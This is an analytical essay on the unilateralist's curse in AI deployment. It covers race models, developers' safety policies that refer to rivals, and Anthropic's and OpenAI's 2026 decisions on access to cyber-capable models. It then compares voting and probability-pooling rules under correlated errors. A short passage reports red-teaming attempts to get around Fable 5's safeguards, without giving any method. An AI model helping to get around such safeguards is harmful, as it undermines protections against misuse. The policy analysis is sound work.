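All of this assumes that developers want the best outcome for everyone. In Tan's race each developer wants the whole prize for itself, and if the two are equally safe there is no saviour premium. Let W be the value of the prize, s the chance that deployment is safe, C the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and K the cost of deploying. The expected payoffs are

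first to deploy: sW − (1 − s)C − K

second: −(1 − s)C

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − s)C, is in both lines and cancels, so going first is better whenever sW is greater than K.

Suppose deployment has an 80 percent chance of being safe and costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. Going first is better than going second if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But the player that goes first expects to gain only if the prize is worth more than 37.5, and the two players together expect to gain only if it is worth more than 62.5. If the prize is worth 30, the player that deploys expects to lose 6, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 if its rival deployed first. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". If the cost of catastrophe rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 but the upper limit rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe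 widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

The conclusion depends mostly on the payoff for going second, which is calculated as if the rival were certain to deploy immediately, with the same chance of a catastrophe. In that case, a player who holds back loses the prize without making a catastrophe any less likely. If both players hold back, however, neither faces the catastrophe. In the example with a prize of 30, a player whose rival is waiting would expect to lose 6 by deploying and nothing by waiting, so it should wait too.

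The cost of catastrophe matters again as soon as there is some doubt about the rival. Let r be the chance that someone else will deploy if this player holds back. Deploying is then better only if

sW − K > (1 − r)(1 − s)C

When r is 1, the right-hand side is zero and Tan's result follows. With a prize of 30 and a catastrophic loss of 100, a player should deploy only if it is more than 30 percent sure that someone else will. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold rises to 93 percent. So a worse catastrophe does discourage deployment, unless the players are nearly certain that someone will deploy anyway.

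Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that reaches a similar conclusion. In it, restraint by both sides is stable when the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the players in this model are choosing whether to start a race, whereas the actual race has already begun and each side should take the other's acceleration as given. The two models therefore differ mainly over r, a factual question about what rivals would do.

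Whether a developer holds back also depends on how many rivals it has. Suppose each rival has a 20 percent chance of deploying, independently of the others. With one rival, r, the chance that at least one rival deploys, is 20 percent, and the player in the example should hold back. With four rivals, r is 59 percent, and the player should deploy, even though no individual rival is more reckless. Tan notes that the cancellation also holds with more than two players, but the larger effect of extra players may be to make it harder to believe that everyone will wait. A racing developer becomes less cautious because it assumes that somebody else will act, whereas a well-meaning agent deciding about a shared step assumes that nobody else will and becomes more cautious.

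Tan's assumption that the winner takes the whole prize is also open to doubt. If the loser of the race receives a quarter of the prize, the lower limit in the example doubles from 12.5 to 25, and if the players share the prize equally, neither has any reason to hurry. AI companies today do not lose their whole market when a rival releases a better product. Tan is writing about artificial general intelligence, and expects whoever has it first to dominate every other player in business and war. That may be correct, but the argument is much weaker for the kind of release developers made in 2026.

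Tan also simplifies the timing of deployment. Deployment becomes safer as research continues, but Tan compares the players' options at a single moment, which leaves out the value of a few more months of safety work. The players are also equally exposed to a catastrophe, which Tan lists as a limitation. A company that would face lawsuits or lose its licence after an accident has more to lose from its own mistake than from a rival's. Tan proposes using this difference deliberately, by requiring a developer to put up money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. In the example, a deposit of 200 would be enough to raise the lower limit to 62.5, the best level for the two players together. Tan concedes that nobody could put up enough to cover a global disaster.

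Better information about rivals would lower r in some cases and raise it in others. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race as long as it shows that nobody is close to deploying, but once it shows that one side is close, the other may rush out an unsafe system.

### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Several developers have put a version of this reasoning in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

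Anthropic changed its policy more substantially in 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for the third version, released on February 24, 2026, is a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

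Firstpost reports that the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the requirement to pause, and that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The introduction to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise describes an environment in which the risks to society depend on many developers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

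These policies respond to a higher r. OpenAI's 2025 clause set a fairly demanding condition, because it applied only after a rival had released a dangerous system, when developers no longer had to guess r. Anthropic's 2026 revision responds to competition in general, which leaves more room for a developer to overestimate how soon its rivals will act.

Even the more demanding kind of clause can spread one developer's mistake to others. If D wrongly judges a release safe and goes ahead with weak safeguards, A, B and C may relax their own. The extra harm is small if D has published its weights, since anyone who wants a dangerous model can already get one. It may be larger if D only rents out access to its model, because D could still withdraw it, and the weaker safeguards at A, B and C would give attackers three more ways in. Such a clause needs to distinguish between these two situations.

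### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide within a week of each other who should have access to AI that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such AI can help defenders repair systems and attackers break into them.

Anthropic acted first, deciding against general release of Claude Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated April 7, reported that it could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that instead gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

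A week later, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, who would all have to verify their identity. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves. It also judged its existing safeguards good enough for broad deployment of its current models, and expected versions of those safeguards to be good enough for more powerful future models.

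According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI was shifting its focus from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI preferred general criteria that many people could meet, while Anthropic chose a short list of organisations. This suggests that the two developers judged differently how best to manage the risk.

These numbers overstate the difference in access to the most capable tools. Most of the thousands of people in OpenAI's programme received existing models with fewer refusals. GPT-5.4-Cyber went only to the highest tiers of users, beginning with a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a successor on May 7, again as a limited preview. Both developers therefore withheld their least restricted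 cybersecurity models from the general public.

The two companies were also judging different models. Mythos Preview was a new model with much stronger abilities than Anthropic's earlier ones, while GPT-5.4-Cyber was a variant of a model OpenAI already offered. If GPT-5.4-Cyber was less dangerous, wider access to it could have been right even by Anthropic's standards. The two releases may have had different true values (V* in the notation of the curse), so the different decisions do not show that either company's estimate contained a larger error. A cleaner comparison would require both companies to assess the same model with the same safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and Britain, who could in principle compare models from several developers.

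On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasises how quickly the company went from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing the model. Anthropic said it had hoped since April to make such abilities widely available once its safeguards were strong enough, and that they now were. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those about cybersecurity and most of those about biology or chemistry. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a general way around the safeguards and failed, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to existing partners.

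Fable 5 with its safeguards was a different product from the one Anthropic had withheld in April, so its release does not mean that Anthropic had changed its mind about the risk. Competition may still have influenced the timing. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release the model safely and quickly, and that to do so it had accepted safeguards that would block some harmless requests. The June release is consistent with both planned improvements to the safeguards and pressure from OpenAI.

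These documents also show little sign of the reasoning that could lift the curse. Anthropic based its April decision on what the model could do and its June decision on how well the safeguards worked. It did not cite OpenAI's restraint as a reason for caution, or OpenAI's wider access as a reason to go ahead. According to the system card, the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were not the reason it withheld the model in April, so another company with the same written rules might have released it.

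Export controls imposed on June 12, three days after the release, made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls barred only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

Anthropic's restraint also had a benefit that the formal models leave out, because they treat holding back as a permanent choice. Anthropic delayed general access for nine weeks, and its partners could use that time to repair software. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws when the project began. A developer can have good reason to wait even if it is sure that a rival will eventually release something similar, provided the delay gives others time to prepare. How much time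 they get also depends on when a rival offers the same abilities to everyone, which Anthropic could not control.

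## Combining many judgments into one decision

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for itself whom to give access to. If the five developers in the earlier example had instead agreed to a binding vote before anyone published weights, they would still have made the errors that produce the unilateralist's curse, but D's error alone would not have decided the outcome.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result about majority votes in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, the theorem has two premises:

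- Independence: whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is right.
- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.

If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1 (counting only odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties).

To see why, suppose three people have voted and two more arrive. The newcomers can change the result only if the vote stands at two to one and both of them side with the minority. They may spoil a correct verdict or rescue a wrong one. If c is each voter's chance of being right, the probabilities are

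spoiling: 3c²(1 − c) × (1 − c)²

rescuing: 3c(1 − c)² × c²

Both probabilities contain the factor 3c²(1 − c)². Dividing it out leaves 1 − c for spoiling and c for rescuing, so a rescue is more likely whenever c is above one half. The same cancellation works for each further pair of voters. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being correct approaches certainty because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes gets close to c, which is more than half.

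For a release with V* = −1, each developer has an 84.1 percent chance of correctly judging it harmful. A majority vote among three developers is right 93.2 percent of the time, among five 96.9 percent, and among seven 98.5 percent. If each developer is right only 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among five is right 68 percent of the time, and it takes about 100 developers to reach 98 percent.

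When c is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. The faulty test in the earlier example, which added a bias of +1.6 to every estimate, would give each developer a 27 percent chance of being right about this release. A majority of the five would be right only 13 percent of the time.

Differences in competence also matter. Suppose one assessor is right 95 percent of the time and four others 60 percent. A majority vote among the five is right about 80 percent of the time, so the group would do better to let the best assessor decide. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, the best rule generally weights each vote by the voter's competence. For independent voters, the right weight is the natural logarithm of c/(1 − c), where c is the voter's probability of being right. This gives the strong assessor a weight of 2.94 and each of the others 0.41,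 so the four together cannot outvote the strong assessor. In practice, the group would first have to know which assessor was the strong one.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because voters who never communicate may still rely on the same evidence. The comparisons below still assume independence.

### Five rules compared

The table applies five rules to five assessors with independent errors. It covers a harmful step (V* = −1) and an equally beneficial one (V* = +1).

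| Rule | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One fixed assessor decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Mean of the five estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Requiring unanimity gives every assessor a veto, which creates the strong bias toward inaction described earlier. Letting any one assessor act alone creates a bias toward action. Taking a majority vote or the mean of the judgments does better than relying on a single assessor on both kinds of step, because it uses more information instead of just reducing one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

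The mean has an advantage over the vote because it reflects the size of each estimate, not just whether the estimate is positive. Even seven voters would approve the harmful step 1.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the mean of five estimates would. But averaging, unlike voting, requires the developers to measure benefits and harms on a common scale.

The vote is also safer than the mean when someone makes an extreme mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, since a majority approves only if the middle estimate is positive. If D's error had been +10 instead of +1.4, the mean of the five estimates would have risen from −0.98 to +0.74, and a group deciding by the mean would have released the model. The vote would still have been four to one against release. The mean's advantage in the table depends on such errors being very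 rare.

### When any unit may accept and when all must

Economists studied the same choice between rules in the 1980s when asking how to organise firms and economies. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways of arranging two fallible reviewers. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project, and anything the first rejects goes to the second. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if the lower reviewer approves it and then the higher one does too. A market is roughly a polyarchy, because if one firm rejects a profitable idea, another may take it up.

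Let g be the chance that a reviewer approves a good project, and b the chance that it approves a bad one. The polyarchy accepts a good project with probability 1 − (1 − g)² and the hierarchy with probability g², and the same formulas hold for bad projects with b in place of g. The polyarchy therefore accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones. The polyarchy is better overall if

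share of good projects × gain × g(1 − g) > share of bad projects × loss × b(1 − b)

Sah and Stiglitz explain this condition through split decisions in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). Both arrangements accept a project that both reviewers like and reject one that both dislike. They differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the polyarchy is better if projects with split decisions are worth accepting on average.

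If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the condition reduces to g + b < 1, where g and b are the shares of good and bad projects that each reviewer approves. This means the reviewers are strict. If each approves 60 percent of good projects and 5 percent of bad ones, they will disagree about 48 percent of the good projects but only 9.5 percent of the bad ones. A split decision is then a favourable sign, and one approval should be enough. If the reviewers are lenient, and each approves 95 percent of good projects and 40 percent of bad ones, they will disagree about 9.5 percent of the good projects and 48 percent of the bad ones, so both should have to approve.

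The assessors in the table are exactly between these cases. They approve 84.1 percent of good steps and 15.9 percent of harmful ones, so two of them are as likely to disagree about a good step as about a harmful one. Whether to go ahead after a split then depends entirely on how common harmful steps are and how much is at stake. In 1984, Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchy were more plausible, but they were writing about ordinary business projects. A failed product usually costs its makers what they spent on it, while a harmful AI release could harm the public many times more than a good one benefits it, which favours requiring more approvals.

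Organisations can also combine the two arrangements. Suppose each of five developers may still act alone but needs approval from two internal reviewers whose errors are independent. The chance that someone takes the harmful step falls from 57.8 to 12.0 percent, and the good step still goes ahead 99.8 percent of the time. This would weaken the curse without a merger or any agreement between companies. But two reviewers in one company probably share much of their evidence, and a second review adds little if it repeats the errors of the first.

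Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation could eliminate almost all mistakes by adding enough layers of this kind. In practice, the reviews would take too much staff and time, and a hierarchy is especially slow because each level has to wait for the one below.

### How the stakes set the number of approvals

Between one approval and unanimity there are intermediate rules. Under a k-of-n rule, a step goes ahead only if at least k of n assessors approve it. If each approves with probability p, the chance that the step goes ahead is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

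C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j assessors out of n. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out which k is best. It depends on the assessors' error rates and on a single number that describes the stakes:

β = (share of harmful steps × loss from one) ÷ (share of good steps × gain from one)

When β is 1, the harm and good expected from a step chosen at random cancel out. β is 100 if harmful and good steps are equally common and a harmful one does 100 times as much damage as a good one does good. It is also 100 if only one step in 11 is harmful but the damage is 1,000 times the gain.

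For the five assessors, each approval multiplies the odds that a step is good by 84.1 ÷ 15.9, or about 5.3, and each objection divides them by the same amount. A vote of three to two leaves one net approval, so it multiplies the odds by 5.3. A vote of four to one multiplies them by 5.3³, or about 149, and a unanimous approval by 5.3⁵, or about 4,190. The group should go ahead if this multiplier is greater than β. Three approvals are enough if β is between 0.19 and 5.3, four are needed if it is between 5.3 and 149, and all five are needed if it is between 149 and 4,190. If β is above 4,190, the group should not go ahead even if all five approve.

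The table gives each rule's average score. A rule that approved every good step and no harmful one would score 1, and one that approved no steps would score 0.

| Approvals required | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step goes ahead | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 100 | Score, β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.94 | −2.13 | −30.07 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.28% | 81.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 | −1.95 |
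| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

A majority vote is best when the stakes are balanced, but with β at 100 it is worse than never acting. The share of good steps the group has to give up to be safe enough from harmful ones also rises steeply with β, reaching 58 percent when β is 1,000.

These results assume that error rates stay fixed as the harm grows, so they apply to a harm that is very large but no easier to recognise. In the curse model, larger harms are easier to recognise. A catastrophe that depends on one overlooked ability is probably closer to the fixed case, whereas nearly everyone would object to an AI model with many obvious dangers.

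Sah and Stiglitz also find that, when the two kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows or its members improve. With β at 100, the assessors in the example need three more approvals than objections however many of them there are, so four of five must approve, but only 12 of 21. If each of the five were right 95 percent of the time, four approvals would be enough even with β at 1,000. Better assessments would therefore let the group approve more good steps at an acceptable risk.

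The right threshold also gives assessors a reason to vote honestly. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that the strategic voting described earlier for unanimous juries can also occur under majority rule. In a jury of 11, one juror's vote is decisive only if the other ten are split five to five. If that juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the jurors' judgments favor guilt by only six to five, which may be too weak to justify a conviction. All 11 may therefore vote to acquit even if each privately thinks the defendant is guilty.

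The same would happen to five developers using majority voting with β at 100. Each would see that a three-to-two vote is too weak to justify release, and would vote against release regardless of its own judgment. If the rule required four approvals, one developer's vote would matter only if exactly three of the other four approved. Its approval would then make the case for release strong enough, and its objection would leave it too weak, so its best choice would be to vote honestly. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that many voters reason strategically when they also care about voting truthfully.

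### Pooling probabilities

A vote discards most of what each developer knows. If developers instead state the probability that a release would cause a disaster, the group can combine their estimates by taking the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The group can then extremize the pooled probability, which means moving it further from 50 percent, often by raising the pooled odds to a power above 1.

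Suppose A, B, C and E put the probability of disaster at 30, 10, 20 and 25 percent. The table compares the results when D says 0.1 percent and when D says one in ten million.

| Method | D says 0.1% | D says 0.00001% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Median | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 2.3% | 0.15% |

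If a disaster would do 20 times as much harm as a safe release would do good, the group should go ahead only if the probability of disaster is below about 4.8 percent. Using either the mean or the median, the group should hold back whatever developer D estimates. Using the geometric mean of odds, D can reverse the decision by changing its estimate from one very low probability to another.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to the geometric mean of odds partly because a single unreliable source can move it without limit. It also notes that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.4 percent, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each event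 one third.

One argument for the geometric mean is that a careful assessor would not say 0.1 percent without strong evidence, and that the arithmetic mean is nearly the same whether an assessor says 0.1 percent or one in ten million. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who had followed the same developing situation for different lengths of time. Those with more extreme forecasts tended to know more, and the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean. The commenter says it has also done better on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website. That record may not carry over to AI disasters, because Metaculus forecasters can learn from thousands of resolved questions how far to trust an extreme number.

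The mean is the right choice if one assessor has the correct model and nobody knows which. It fails when a mistaken assessor gives a high probability to something the others know to be very rare. In an example from another comment on the essay, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and the tenth person puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like an excellent bet.

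Using the median avoids that mistake but can lead to the opposite one, discarding an unusual estimate that is right. Suppose ten people are asked how likely a person is to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess from the sequence's length that the chance is tiny, while the tenth looks it up and finds that it belongs to the virus that causes COVID-19. The median is still tiny, because the estimate from the only person who checked barely affects it. The same could happen to the estimate of a developer that was the only one to discover a dangerous ability, so the group should ask why an estimate is unusual before discarding it.

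Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from 50 percent. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50 percent, and two experts with separate evidence each conclude that it is 25 percent. Each has found evidence of three to one against the event, so their combined evidence is nine to one against it. The right answer is therefore 10 percent, which is lower than either expert's figure. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain that every expert's forecast includes the prior information, so an average counts it several times. Extremizing corrects for this repetition. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in one model of forecasters' information, a small push away from 50 percent is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to worsen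 it.

But when an event is rare, the pooled forecast should be pushed away from the event's usual rate rather than from 50 percent. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives an example in which it rains on 20 percent of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30 percent. The forecasters have evidence for rain, so the pooled figure should move up, but pushing it away from 50 percent would move it down.

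The mistake could be serious for AI. Suppose the prior probability that a release causes a disaster is 1 percent, and all five developers conclude after testing that it is 10 percent. Extremizing away from 50 percent, by raising the odds to the power of 1.5, lowers the estimate to 3.6 percent. But each developer has found evidence that multiplies the odds of disaster by 11. The combined probability is above 99.9 percent if the five sets of evidence are independent, and still 10 percent if all five developers relied on the same test.

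Nobody can choose between those answers from the five numbers alone. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information weakens the case for extremizing, and can make it right to move the average back toward the prior. The prior itself is also hard to establish for a new technology. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden show that if experts' information has diminishing returns and the group doesn't know the prior, no pooling rule can guarantee more than 2/k − 1/k² of the improvement that k experts would achieve by sharing all their evidence. For five experts that is 36 percent, compared with 20 percent for trusting one at random in the worst case they construct. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis that presents the same research, a group that does know the prior can get a substantially better guarantee by averaging the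 experts' estimates and then moving the average away from the prior.

These findings favour sharing test results before pooling estimates. If developers could see one another's evidence, they could work out how much of it overlapped and wouldn't need to guess how far to move the pooled estimate towards 0% or 100%.

### Assessors with something to gain

Pooling gives a self-interested developer a reason to misreport, and how much misreporting helps depends on the pooling method. If the group uses the mean of the value estimates, developer D can get its release approved by reporting any figure above +5.3 instead of its true +0.4. The others may respond by exaggerating too, until the reports contain little information about the risk. Under a majority vote, exaggerating doesn't help D, because its true estimate already counts as one approval.

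Taking the mean of the developers' probabilities limits how much one developer can change the result by exaggerating, but the limit differs by direction. If five developers all honestly estimate the risk at 20 percent, one that reports zero instead lowers the mean by 4 points, while one that reports 100 percent raises it by 16. A company that wants to stop a rival's release therefore has more influence than one that wants to get its own approved. The geometric mean of odds has no such limit. A single report of exactly zero would make the pooled probability zero, whatever the other developers reported.

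Votes are vulnerable to developers that always vote the same way, whatever the evidence. If one of five always approves, the chance that a majority lets the harmful step through rises from 3.1 to 12.1 percent. If two always approve, it is 40 percent. Requiring four approvals reduces the chance to 1.4 percent with one such developer and 6.8 percent with two, but then any two developers that always object can block every release. Excluding a developer from votes on its own model would remove the most obvious temptation to approve, but its rivals would still be tempted to object.

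Forecasting contests discourage misreporting by scoring each forecast against what happened, using a rule that gives honest probabilities the best expected score. This works poorly for releases the group holds back, because no one learns what would have happened, so a developer that exaggerated the danger would never lose points.

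## What correlated errors do to the comparison

The figures so far for the five developers are based on the assumption that their errors are independent. If the five rely on some of the same tests, averaging their estimates will remove less of the error. But the most optimistic developer's estimate will also be closer to the others, so letting any one of them act will add less risk.

### How much an average is worth

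Let ρ be the correlation between the developers' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Suppose each error has a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation) and every pair of errors has the same correlation. The variance of the sum of five errors includes each error's own variance, which makes 5, plus ρ for each of the 20 ordered pairs. Dividing 5 + 20ρ by 5² gives the variance of the mean. For n estimates, the formula is

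variance of the mean = (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

This is the same as ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. Adding estimates shrinks the second term but leaves the first untouched. Since the mean of n independent estimates has a variance of 1/n, a correlated set is worth

effective number of estimates = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, five estimates are worth 1.7 independent ones, 20 are worth 1.9, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

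*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and reports that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) restates Clemen and Winkler's formula for equally correlated experts.

The formula also helps in choosing whom to add to a group. If four assessors' errors correlate at 0.8, their mean has an error variance of 0.85. A fifth assessor like them would lower it only to 0.84, while one whose errors were independent of theirs would lower it to 0.63, even if that assessor's typical error were 50 percent larger. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) finds that a crowd does best when its members' judgments are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high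 when another is too low.

### Five assessors at four levels of correlation

The table gives the probability that a release with V* = −1 goes ahead. The value 0.77 is the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports between the forecasting errors of three AI models from different companies.

| Arrangement | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.77 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 41.4% | 31.7% | 15.9% |
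| One fixed assessor decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 15.9% |
| Mean of the five estimates | 1.3% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

If the developers' errors were fully correlated, one project, five rivals and a pooled vote would all reach the same decisions. Merging the developers would then have no unilateralist's curse to remove and no benefit of pooling to lose. Correlation weakens the problem of vetoes in the same way.

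Between the extremes, the two effects can shrink at different rates. With independent errors, letting one fixed assessor decide instead of letting anyone act lowers the risk by 42 percentage points, and using the mean of five estimates lowers it by another 14.6. At a correlation of 0.77, the first reduction is still about 16 points, but the second is only 2.5. For this release, highly correlated developers would therefore gain much more from making a single joint decision than from basing it on five estimates. The difference is smaller for a more harmful release. With V* = −2 and the same correlation, the risk is 6.2 percent if anyone may act, 2.3 percent with one assessor and 1.3 percent with the mean, so pooling still removes about two fifths of the single assessor's risk.

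The effective number of estimates is therefore a poor guide to the severity of the unilateralist's curse. Five developers' estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent estimates when averaged, but the five developers release the harmful model as often as about three independent developers would. Going from five to 20 developers at the same correlation raises the chance that at least one releases the model from 41 to 65 percent, but lowers the chance that a decision based on the mean would release it only from 9.8 to 8.4 percent. Adding more estimates could not bring that second chance below 7.9 percent.

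These comparisons all hold each developer's accuracy fixed, but sharing evidence raises accuracy as well as correlation. Suppose each of the five developers runs one test, with errors independent of the others', and they all publish their results. If every developer then adopts the average, they all make the same error, but its typical size falls from 1 to 0.45. The harmful release then goes ahead only 1.3 percent of the time, even if any one developer may act alone.

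A low correlation can likewise be a bad sign. Suppose half of each developer's error variance is shared by all five and half is specific to that developer, so ρ is 0.5. If carelessness tripled the developer-specific variance, ρ would fall to 0.25. The effective number of estimates would rise from 1.7 to 2.5, but the mean would be less accurate, with its error variance rising from 0.6 to 0.8. For this reason, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), a study of teams of AI models estimating quantities, never treats a low correlation on its own as evidence of diversity.

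### How assessors who never communicate can err together

A secret ballot prevents one voter from influencing another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Anything that affects several voters can push them in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives shared evidence, concepts, methods and surroundings as examples.

Shared causes can be unrelated to the question being judged. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of sunny weather that makes all the jurors in a trial more inclined to see the good in the defendant. One juror favouring acquittal is then evidence of sunny weather, and sunny weather makes the next juror more likely to favour acquittal too. AI developers might be similarly influenced by a month of enthusiastic press coverage or a recent accident in another industry.

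In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert sees the same set of cues, such as test results, gives each cue a weight, and adds some error of their own. The experts' opinions correlate more if the cues are correlated with each other, if there are more cues, or if the experts weight them similarly.

Developers who disagree about how to weigh the evidence can still make highly correlated errors. Suppose two developers see the same two test results, and the tests' errors are independent. One developer gives the first test twice the weight of the second, and the other does the reverse. The developers' errors still have a correlation of 0.8. If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one laboratory wrote both tests, the correlation between the developers' errors rises to 0.93.

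Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine each forecast the magazine's annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Part of that presumably reflects skill, since forecasts that track the actual outcomes tend to agree, so the correlation between their errors may have been different.

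Shared concepts are harder to notice than shared data. Suppose all five developers define a dangerous model as one that helps a novice make a known pathogen. Even if each designed its own test and ran it in secret, all five might still approve a model that helps an expert design a new pathogen.

### Jurors who all have the same evidence

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters' judgments are related only through the truth. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this assumption is wrong for courtrooms and many expert panels, where the truth affects jurors' judgments only through the evidence they share. If that evidence is misleading, even a perfectly competent juror will probably be wrong.

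Suppose five developers all rely on one set of tests. The tests point to the right answer for 90 percent of releases and to the wrong one for 10 percent, and each developer independently reads them correctly 80 percent of the time. A developer can be right by reading good tests correctly or by misreading bad ones, so its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent

A majority vote among five is right 85 percent of the time, and one among 25 is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, 25 voters who were each right 74 percent of the time would produce a correct majority 99.5 percent of the time. Dietrich and List prove that, in their model, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is 90 percent here, as the number of voters grows, because adding voters reduces the effect of mistakes in reading the tests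 but not of flaws in the tests themselves.

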